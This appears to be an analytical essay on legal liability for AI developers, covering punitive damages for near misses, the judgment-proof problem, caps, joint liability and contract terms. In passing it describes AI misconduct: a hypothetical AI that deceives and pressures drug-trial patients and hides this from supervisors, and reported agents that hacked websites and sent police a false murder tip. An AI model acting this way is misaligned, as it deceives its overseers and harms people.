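Lawyers broadly agree that a developer must take reasonable care, and that following official rules doesn't automatically protect it. They have not settled how much care a developer must take to stop misuse, whether a model is a product, or how to divide damages among the companies and users involved. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026) found few precedents on any of these issues. It is also uncertain how criminal law applies to AI agents that hack on their own initiative, because hacking offences generally require proof of human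 intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that experts quoted in the press have doubted whether US law covers rogue agents.

### Charging for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the largest disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, therefore proposes that courts charge a developer for the risk of catastrophe when its system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The charge would be punitive damages, an award above the victim's loss.

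In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm was $2 billion. Dividing this among the patients would give each one $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

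The size of the award must also depend on how often such accidents happen. In the worked example, a developer that spends the ideal $9 billion on care still leaves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is $10 billion of expected harm a year. Suppose the same weaknesses also cause smaller accidents, with a 5% chance each year. To make the developer expect to pay $10 billion a year, a court would have to charge it

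$10 billion / 0.05 = $200 billion

for each accident, in addition to compensating the victims. There would be 50 such accidents for every disaster. In the *Your AI Breaks It?* essay, Weil considers cases in which there are 1,000 warning shots, as the essay calls them, or only 10. The table shows the award needed in each case, with the same 1-in-1,000 disaster.

| Near misses for every disaster | Average frequency of near misses | Punitive award for each |
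|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one a year | $10 billion |
| 50 | one in 20 years | $200 billion |
| 10 | one in 100 years | $1 trillion |

Courts can spread the charge over many cases when near misses are frequent. Weil concedes that the scheme breaks down when they are rare, because the awards would have to be larger than any company could pay.

When an accident has several victims, the court must divide the award between them. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the formula

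S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to do. The last fraction is included because preventing some kinds of accident reduces the risk of catastrophe more than preventing others. E_P is the percentage by which the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions cut the plaintiff's expected loss by 1%, and E_A is the average of that figure over all the compensable harm. E_P is 1 if halving the risk of this kind of injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth.

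Suppose the accident with a 5% chance injures 1,000 people, who lose $2 million each. The total loss is $2 billion, but the expected loss, C_T, is $100 million. If the last fraction is 1, each plaintiff receives $10 billion × (2 / 100), or $200 million, and together they receive $200 billion. Weil suggests that a court could estimate C_T by adding up the harm the system actually did. That would set C_T at $2 billion and reduce the total award to $10 billion. A developer with a 5% chance of paying $10 billion expects to pay $500 million a year, a twentieth of the risk it creates. The shortcut therefore works only where some accident was almost certain.

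### Who would estimate the odds

A jury that awards $200 billion for a disaster that never happened must rely on someone's estimate of how likely the disaster was. Weil suggests that specialists test the system for each route to catastrophe, estimating the probability that it could cause the disaster that way and, if it could, the probability that it would. Adding up the probabilities for all the routes gives a minimum, since the testers will have missed some. The jury would have to use the probability as it looked when the developer made its decision, setting aside what people know by the time of the trial, which is that the system was flawed but failed before doing anything worse.

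Weil answers the objection that nobody can make such estimates reliably by arguing that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate, even an unstated one, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a precaution is worth its cost. A jury would at least have one system's failure to go on, unlike a regulator who must guess before anything has gone wrong.

The worked example also supports Weil here. If juries always underestimated the probability by a factor of ten, and the developer could pay what they awarded, it would spend $2.2 billion a year on care instead of $9 billion. The total cost to society would be about $34 billion a year, compared with $19 billion at best and $100 billion with no care. If juries overestimated tenfold, the developer would spend $30.6 billion, for about the same total cost. In this example, a poor estimate is far better than none, but an overestimate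 could also lead a company to abandon a system worth building.

A more serious objection is that developers might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. If a developer cut the annual chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% without making a disaster any less likely, the formula would raise the award from $200 billion to $1 trillion. The developer would still expect to pay $10 billion a year, so it would gain nothing. But if it had only $200 billion, it couldn't pay the larger award. It would then expect to pay $2 billion a year, so preventing near misses would save it $8 billion a year. Weil acknowledges that this could happen, but sees no strong reason to expect it.

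The law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove about an AI accident, and judges dislike awards many times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional, and the patients in the drug trial would get 200 times theirs. The Court had upheld an award of more than 500 times the loss in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they could not overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution, so an award of $200 billion would be hard to defend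 on appeal.

Weil's method depends on near misses that do real damage and that victims can discover. Near misses seem frequent enough for it to work. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies and government websites, and *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. But the visa forms went unprocessed and the police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody had a loss to sue over, and Anthropic learned of the incidents only months later. The most informative warnings may often be like these and do no damage.

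### Tort law as the centrepiece or a supplement

Weil made this case partly in reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who want both tort law and regulation but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They argue that courts can judge each case on its facts while regulators struggle to keep up with the technology, and that an industry finds it harder to lobby judges in 50 states than a single agency. But cases take years, sometimes decades, and most end in a settlement that makes no new law. They think even a perfectly designed system of lawsuits would deter too little, because victims would be too scattered or the harm too large to collect.

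Another worry is that liability deters developers only to the extent that they believe their models are risky. A company that wrongly thinks its model is safe expects few lawsuits, so the most overconfident developers would go ahead fastest. A rule that requires every company to take certain precautions applies to the overconfident ones too.

Weil accepts the complaint about speed and proposes that legislatures settle the rules in advance, since developers respond to the liability they expect. For overconfident developers, Weil recommends compulsory insurance, because an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously. Weil also argues that because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, an agency can require only existing methods, while a company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to invent better ones. Only strict liability gives that reason, because under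 negligence a developer that follows accepted practice doesn't have to pay for the injuries it causes.

Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could stop work that does more good than harm, because developers collect only part of the benefits of AI. Weil replies that grants and prizes would reward developers for those benefits better than letting them impose risks on strangers. Weil's argument is sound economics, but it depends on governments paying subsidies roughly in line with the benefits.

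The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Weil also concedes that lawsuits cannot handle election interference, foreign courts that refuse to enforce judgments, or a government that takes over AI development. The two sides disagree mainly about the largest disasters, and who is right depends on whether damaging near misses will be common and whether judges would accept awards based on harm that never happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case under current US law, because courts have not adopted the punitive damages that Weil's argument needs. Legislation of the kind Weil proposes could shift the balance.

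### The push for strict liability in autumn 2026

Strict liability gained support in Washington after the summer's hacks. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that state tort law and the FTC's powers could already hold AI companies to account, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a split among Republicans at the hearing. Josh Hawley, who chaired it, called AI agents a product and said their makers should pay if one crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst were more concerned about falling behind China.

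Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. This standard is much closer to negligence than to strict liability. The bill would amend the federal computer fraud law, so it would not help the victims of a pathogen. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, a threat that, unlike damages, does not shrink when the company runs out of money.

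Other proposals would change who can sue and what they must show:

- The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It comes closest to the externality problem.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* explains. States could still give stronger protection.
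- Senators also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would work before an accident, and without a plaintiff.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source concern is plausible because developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download, and few would give one away if they had to pay for the harm others caused with it. Whether this is a reason to reject strict liability depends on how dangerous the model is. Weil answers that strict liability deters a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that developers should be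 deterred in that case.

Developers have also asked Congress to override state laws on AI. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout groups this with their requests for an exemption from the law against collusion and for a regulator of their own. Because tort law is mostly state law, a broadly worded override could block many of the lawsuits that Bessent and Sacks rely on.

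### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed them. They need not prove that the developer was careless. If the developer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is probable but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

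These rules remove several of the obstacles that American plaintiffs face. The directive also stops EU countries from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A hospital or bank that an AI agent shut down would have to sue under ordinary national law. The directive provides only compensation, so a developer would owe nothing under it for a disaster that nearly happened. A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. The defence would be most useful to a developer whose system failed in a way nobody had seen before.

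## Limited liability and bankruptcy

Even a plaintiff who wins on every point can collect only what the developer owns plus what its insurance pays. If that is less than the damages, the developer is judgment-proof. The victims cannot collect the rest from shareholders, because under limited liability a company's owners can lose only what they invested. This rule encourages investment, since few people would buy shares in a company if they could lose their homes over its debts. But it also limits the loss a developer considers when deciding how much to spend on precautions, and a catastrophic failure could do harm many times greater than that loss.

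### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. They lose $30,000, just as they would have if the harm had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. An injurer with assets A who might do harm H, and who faces strict liability, therefore chooses the level of care x that minimises

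x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A),

where p(x) is again the probability of an accident. The best level for society is where −p′(x)H = 1, with p′(x) standing for the change in probability that an extra dollar brings, but the injurer stops where −p′(x)A = 1. If A is smaller than H, this happens sooner, because each dollar of care lowers the probability by less than the one before. Injurers with very few assets take no care at all, and care rises with assets from there.

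Suppose the developer in the worked example is worth $900 billion. The disaster would still do $10 trillion of harm, but the most the developer can lose is $900 billion, so its spending in billions of dollars is

x = √(0.01 × 900) − 1 = 2.

The company spends $2 billion a year on prevention instead of $9 billion, and the yearly chance of disaster is 0.33% instead of 0.1%. Prevention spending and expected harm add up to about $35 billion a year, compared with the lowest possible total of $19 billion. Spending a third billion would prevent $8.3 billion of expected harm but save the company only $750 million, so the company doesn't spend it.

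The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out an opposing effect. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care costs the owners slightly less than it appears to. In the example, this adds less than $2 million to the $2 billion because the chance of bankruptcy is small. Trout also concludes that the effect cannot offset the judgment-proof problem for rare catastrophes.

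The limit on losses also affects which precautions a company chooses. A measure that cut the harm of the disaster from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would be worth as much to society as one that halved its probability, but it would be worth nothing to the company, because either loss would bankrupt it. Such companies have a financial reason to neglect plans for containing an accident once it has begun.

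Firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for also have a reason to build things they should not. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion expects to spend $2 billion a year on care and to lose an average of $3 billion a year from disasters. It will go ahead with any system worth more than $5 billion a year to it, though the cost to society is $35 billion a year.

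Shavell finds that the problem is usually smaller under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care then owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. In the example, the $900 billion company would still ignore a correctly set standard of $9 billion, because meeting it costs $9 billion a year and falling short costs $5 billion. The two costs are equal for a company worth $2.5 trillion, which would spend only $4 billion on care under strict liability. A company worth more than that does best to meet the standard in full. A few of the largest technology companies are worth that much, so negligence could lead them to take more care, but only if courts set the standard far above what the industry does now.

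Companies in this position will not choose to insure themselves either, because most of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. That share would be 70% for Shavell's injurer with $30,000 and 91% for the $900 billion developer.

### What the owners can lose

The $900 billion already includes the profits the company would lose if customers left, because investors pay that much for the shares in expectation of future profits. If a disaster destroys the company, the owners lose the same $900 billion whether the cause is a court judgment, a boycott or a government order to shut down. Adding these losses together would count the same profits twice, and punitive damages cannot raise the total either.

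The people who run a company may believe they have more to lose than its share price reflects. A founder convinced that the company will one day be worth $9 trillion would expect a catastrophe to destroy that much value, and in the example would spend nearly the ideal amount on precautions. That founder would also consider every month of delay very expensive.

An AI company's owners could also lose a good deal in a disaster while its victims receive almost nothing. Much of the company's value lies in its staff, reputation and expected growth, which could vanish within days, and the victims would share only what was left.

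### Oil wells and toxic waste

Texas has tested the theory on small companies. An oil producer is supposed to plug its wells when they run dry, since an open well can pollute groundwater. Before 2001, many small producers could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug their wells. Texas then required every producer to put up a bond. Producers could deposit their own assets or pay an insurer to guarantee payment to the state, and insurers charged more for producers with poor safety records or weak finances.

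Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, measured the effect by comparing similar producers that came under the rule months apart. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended on when it first applied, so the timing was unrelated to how safe the producer was. The rule pushed about 6% of producers out of business immediately, raising the usual exit rate by almost 70%. Most of those that left were small, and they were more likely to have bad environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil output by about 4% on average, and the largest 20% did not change theirs. Producers abandoned far fewer unplugged wells, and blowouts and violations of water protection rules also fell.

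The published version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Violations of the water rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Shavell's model predicts this, because the large drillers already had enough assets to lose. The study is strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem exists and that making companies carry cover can reduce it. But some of the improvement came from bad operators leaving, and policymakers are unlikely to want companies to leave an industry with only a few leading ones.

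Companies can also move a liability to someone who cannot pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are often sold and are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenues. The wells produce about as much after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly run its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary.

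*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tests how much limited liability protection matters. US law makes whoever operates a polluting site pay to clean it up, but before 1998 federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's site. Some courts held the parent liable if it had enough control over the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is generally liable only if it ran the site itself or abused the separation between the two companies. The ruling gave new protection to parents in regions whose courts had been stricter and changed little elsewhere.

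Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions of subsidiaries in the two groups before and after the ruling. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. The subsidiaries were not producing more, so the rise probably came from lower investment in equipment to reduce pollution. This is much smaller than the effect in the worked example, where limited liability more than triples the risk. But the ruling removed only part of the parents' exposure, and both studies concern pollution, which happens often enough for regulators to count it. The studies are good evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose, but they cannot show how strongly an AI developer would respond to a limit on its losses from something that has never happened.

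### Character.AI

Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, after the Florida suit and similar suits by families of teenage users. The company estimated its assets and debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). Three years earlier, investors had valued it at $1 billion.

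Character.AI has filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy but is still operating and looking for a buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. Disney's offer is the opening bid in an auction (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*), so creditors could receive more.

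A company's bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against it. People with injury claims then join the other unsecured creditors, who split what remains after lenders with collateral are paid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI lists more than 200 creditors.

In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and it hired the founders. The payment was at least 27 times what Character.AI now says it owns, and much of the money went to investors instead of staying in the business. Nobody has shown that the purpose was to avoid paying victims, and the first family did not sue until after the deal. But the deal shows how a company's value can reach its owners before victims sue. The families could still pursue Google, Character.AI's co-defendant in the Florida case, because the pause on lawsuits normally protects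 only the company that filed for bankruptcy.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.ai collapsed. In its court filings, the company listed its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The case therefore isn't an example of victims bankrupting an AI developer, and it provides little evidence about whether the company was less careful because it had little to lose.

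It does show that an AI company with millions of users can have almost nothing left for people with claims against it. The harm was terrible for the families, but it was not catastrophic in the sense used here, because it happened to users separately and not in a single event. If damages on that scale are hard to collect from a small developer, the damages from a catastrophe would far exceed what it could pay.

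### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

The leading developers are much richer than Character.AI. In 2025 Trout asked whether they could survive a bill of $20 billion, chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value of more than $1 trillion. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because they had little cash to spare but might have been able to raise more from investors.

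Both companies have grown much larger since then. Trout put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion. At the end of November 2026, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Its losses also grew, from an estimated $5 billion in all of 2024 to an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). At that rate, a $20 billion judgment would be less than OpenAI loses in two quarters. Anthropic, which Trout valued at about $60 billion, raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Elon Musk's xAI, which Trout judged fairly safe because of Musk's wealth and its large data centre, has since become part of SpaceX.

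It makes sense for investors to pay a $20 billion bill to save a company worth hundreds of billions, even though paying victims won't produce the growth they expect when they fund losses. A company's total value is therefore a better guide than its cash to whether it is judgment-proof, and by that measure Trout's conclusion is stronger now than in 2025.

Trout, who had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, later argued that other problems matter more, including the race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy, and overconfident founders. For example, Trout expects that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

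That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the largest disasters. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars already has far more than $20 billion to lose, so a cash reserve of that size would hardly change its incentives. The table shows what companies of different values would do about the risk of a $10 trillion disaster under the worked example's assumptions. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

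| Value of the company | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of disaster | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 0.58% | 58 |
| 900 | 2 | 0.33% | 35 |
| 3,000 | 4.5 | 0.18% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 19 |

Even a company worth $3 trillion spends only half of the ideal amount. The table suggests that Trout is right about some accidents and wrong about larger ones. The leading developers could pay for an accident that did $20 billion of harm, which is catastrophic by California's definition, but they could not pay for a pandemic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any company is worth.

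As developers become more valuable, they have more to lose, so this problem shrinks if the possible harm stays the same. But more capable systems may be able to do more harm, and it isn't clear whether developers' value or the possible harm is growing faster.

### Fear of going out of business

Shavell's model treats bankruptcy as the loss of whatever a company owns today. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric add in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017) that the owners also lose future profits. According to Trout, their main result is that losing future profits can make companies either too careful or even less careful than Shavell's model predicts.

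Companies can become too careful when an accident is the main thing that could bankrupt them. For example, a company might be able to raise only $5 billion quickly but have a business worth $100 billion if it survives. An accident that did $20 billion of harm might force it to close, which would cost its owners $100 billion, five times the harm. The company would then spend more on precautions than the harm they prevent. This can only happen when the harm is smaller than the value of the company, so it cannot apply to a $10 trillion disaster.

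For many companies, the greater danger is running out of money because the business is doing badly, and every dollar they spend on care makes that more likely. Suppose each extra $1 billion of care raised the $900 billion developer's yearly chance of failing for ordinary commercial reasons by 0.1 percentage points. That would add $0.9 billion to the cost of each $1 billion of care, and the developer would spend about $1.2 billion a year instead of $2 billion, leaving a 0.46% chance of disaster. Trout thinks this is the more realistic case for AI start-ups, which depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Falling behind competitors is a more immediate threat to them than a lawsuit over a rare catastrophe.

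Some evidence from other industries supports this. Trout cites studies in which companies with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though tight budgets could explain that without any change in motive. The model also assumes that care can only reduce profits. That assumption fits pollution control, but an AI developer that makes its model more reliable may sell more of it.

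Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help companies in financial trouble and would rather require them to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that such a rule would put more companies close to failure, which is the condition that makes them careless. The objection is fair for a start-up that only just meets the minimum, but less so for a company that has to raise new capital before it can begin dangerous work. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that both asset minimums and compulsory insurance can shut out companies with few assets whose work is worth doing. Compulsory insurance also tends to make companies more careful only where insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful where insurers cannot.

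### Caps on liability

Governments sometimes cap damages by law, usually to encourage an industry that would otherwise struggle to get insurance. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Operators must carry $500 million of insurance for each plant site. If damages from an accident exceed that amount, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider what more the victims need.

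In return, the operators cannot use most of the usual defences after a serious accident, and all claims go to them even if a supplier was at fault. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same combination for AI developers. They would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, nobody else would be liable, the law would cap the total, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout answers the objection that a cap makes companies careless by pointing out that bankruptcy already caps their liability. If the legal cap were well above what a developer could pay, and the developer had to insure up to the cap, it would bear more of the risk than it does today.

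In the worked example, a liability cap with matching insurance increases the developer's spending on care if the cap is high and insurers can observe care. A $16 billion cap like the nuclear one would cut that spending to nothing. A $2 trillion cap with matching insurance would raise it from $2 billion to about $3.5 billion, because the developer's premiums would fall as it became safer. Trout, however, thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would only lead companies to reduce their activity, without making them take more care, because spending on safety hardly responds at that level. The argument for a moderate cap depends heavily on that assumption, and Trout gives no evidence for it. In the example, a $200 billion cap with matching insurance leads to only $0.4 billion of care, less than the company would spend with no cap.

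Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the act made the operator of an offshore well pay the whole cost of cleaning up, but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. BP, which operated the well, voluntarily gave up the cap, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60 billion. BP survived, which is some evidence that a large company can absorb a bill three times the size of Trout's test. The same exceptions would give victims less help against an AI developer, since there are few federal safety rules for it to break.

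Some recent bills would protect AI developers further. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from some suits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work. That bill has little to do with catastrophes, but an Illinois bill, SB 3444, addresses them. It would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion of property damage, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill.

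Price-Anderson guarantees victims about $16 billion in exchange for the liability cap. The Illinois bill would create no fund for victims, and it would apply to the events for which the ordinary incentive to take care is already weakest. A protected developer would still have some reason to be careful, because it could lose customers after a disaster. But it would have less reason than it has now whenever its business might survive the disaster.

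### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also expect the government to bail it out. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Companies and investors can predict this and take more risk. They also seldom pay for the protection. Trout points out that under Price-Anderson and the federal programme that reinsures terrorism losses, the government has charged roughly flat rates rather than more for greater risk.

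Suppose investors in the $900 billion developer think there is a 50% chance that the government would rescue it after a disaster and leave their shares untouched. Their expected loss from a disaster falls to $450 billion. The developer then spends about $1.1 billion a year on care, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.47%.

The effect of a government rescue on how careful owners are depends heavily on its terms. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80%, and the existing shareholders lost most of their money. Owners who expect similar terms have nearly as much reason to be careful as they would if they expected the company to fail. But the company's lenders have less reason to worry if they expect a rescue, and may not charge it more for taking risks. Government aid paid directly to victims doesn't reduce the developer's loss unless it leads courts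 or politicians to demand less from the developer.

The US government has said that it won't rescue AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee financing for data centres, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Bessent's promise in 2026 not to become a "liability shield" suggests the same policy. Such promises would be harder to keep after a disaster if hospitals, banks and the armed forces relied on the company's systems, or if officials believed that letting it fail would help China.

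### Making developers liable for one another

Friedman proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the others should pay the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its estimated riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from US state funds through which surviving insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Friedman expects the proposal to compensate more victims and to give developers a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

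Friedman's rule would compensate victims fairly well. Suppose there are five developers worth $900 billion each, and one causes $2 trillion of harm. At present, its victims could receive at most $900 billion. Under Friedman's rule, the other four would pay the remaining $1.1 trillion, or $275 billion each if they split it equally, although raising that much cash would be very hard.

The effect on care is less direct. In the version Friedman considers simplest, the other companies pay only after the company responsible can pay no more. Its owners would lose the same $900 billion from a disaster as they would today, so they would still spend $2 billion a year to prevent it. All of the improvement in care would have to come from the pressure the companies put on one another.

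That pressure could be strong. If any developer caused the $10 trillion disaster, all five would be ruined. Each of the other four has a 0.33% chance of causing one in a given year, so every developer would expect to lose about $12 billion a year from its rivals' failures. If the five could agree to act as one company with $4.5 trillion at stake, each would spend

x = √(0.01 × 4,500) − 1 ≈ 5.7

billion dollars a year, and the risk from each would fall to 0.15%. If they could not agree, each would go on spending $2 billion.

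An agreement would require rivals to let one another check their unreleased models, which contain their most valuable secrets. Friedman thinks antitrust law would allow genuine cooperation on safety, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The formula for contributions is also weak because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size. A careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size unless regulators also found a way to measure care. Developers in other countries, and companies that build on models anyone can download, could create risk without contributing.

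Friedman also considers making the other developers pay before the responsible developer is bankrupt, because that developer might be close to an important safety breakthrough or its staff and technology might end up with someone worse. This would weaken the developer's incentive to take care, just as a government rescue would. If it had to pay only half its value, it would spend $1.1 billion a year on care instead of $2 billion. Friedman's remedies include treating the others' contributions as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

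Congress made nuclear operators contribute to the cost of one another's accidents, and the industry learned to police itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share its findings. Trout's 2024 paper describes a case in which the institute told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive lost the job. This is encouraging, but the operators had other reasons to police one another. They feared the regulator, and losing the public's trust would have hurt them all. Most were also local monopolies that competed little for customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they have more to gain from a rival's trouble and more to hide from one another.

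Joint liability would also not make it easier to win a case. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely hold the first developer liable, the others will have little reason to worry about paying damages.

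## Enterprise contracts and insurance

Optimists think that companies with their own money at stake can make developers careful without waiting for a court. Many businesses now depend on AI models, and the larger ones have lawyers and security teams who can refuse to buy until the developer answers their questions and accepts liability for some of the losses. Insurers can cover part of the remaining risk and charge riskier developers more. Developers would then pay for the risk of a disaster every year, and could lower their premiums by becoming safer, even if no disaster had ever happened.

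This works best for losses that customers would suffer themselves. The contracts that developers publish, and the insurance they could buy in 2026, do not cover most of the harm from a catastrophic failure.

### What the published contracts cover

Businesses use Anthropic's models under its *Commercial Terms of Service* unless they negotiate other terms. Neither side can claim lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses from the other. A customer can claim other losses only up to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the damage. California law, which governs the contract for customers outside Europe, does not let a company limit its liability for wilful injury.

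OpenAI's *Services Agreement* contains the same two limits with more exceptions. Neither limit applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. A customer can also claim indirect losses if OpenAI broke its promises on security or confidentiality, but still no more than a year's payments. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of the contract, had the same cap. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google caps claims over its Gemini API, through which programmers use its models, at 12 months' payments, or can choose to supply the service again instead. Individual ChatGPT users can claim up to $100 or what they paid in a year, whichever is larger.

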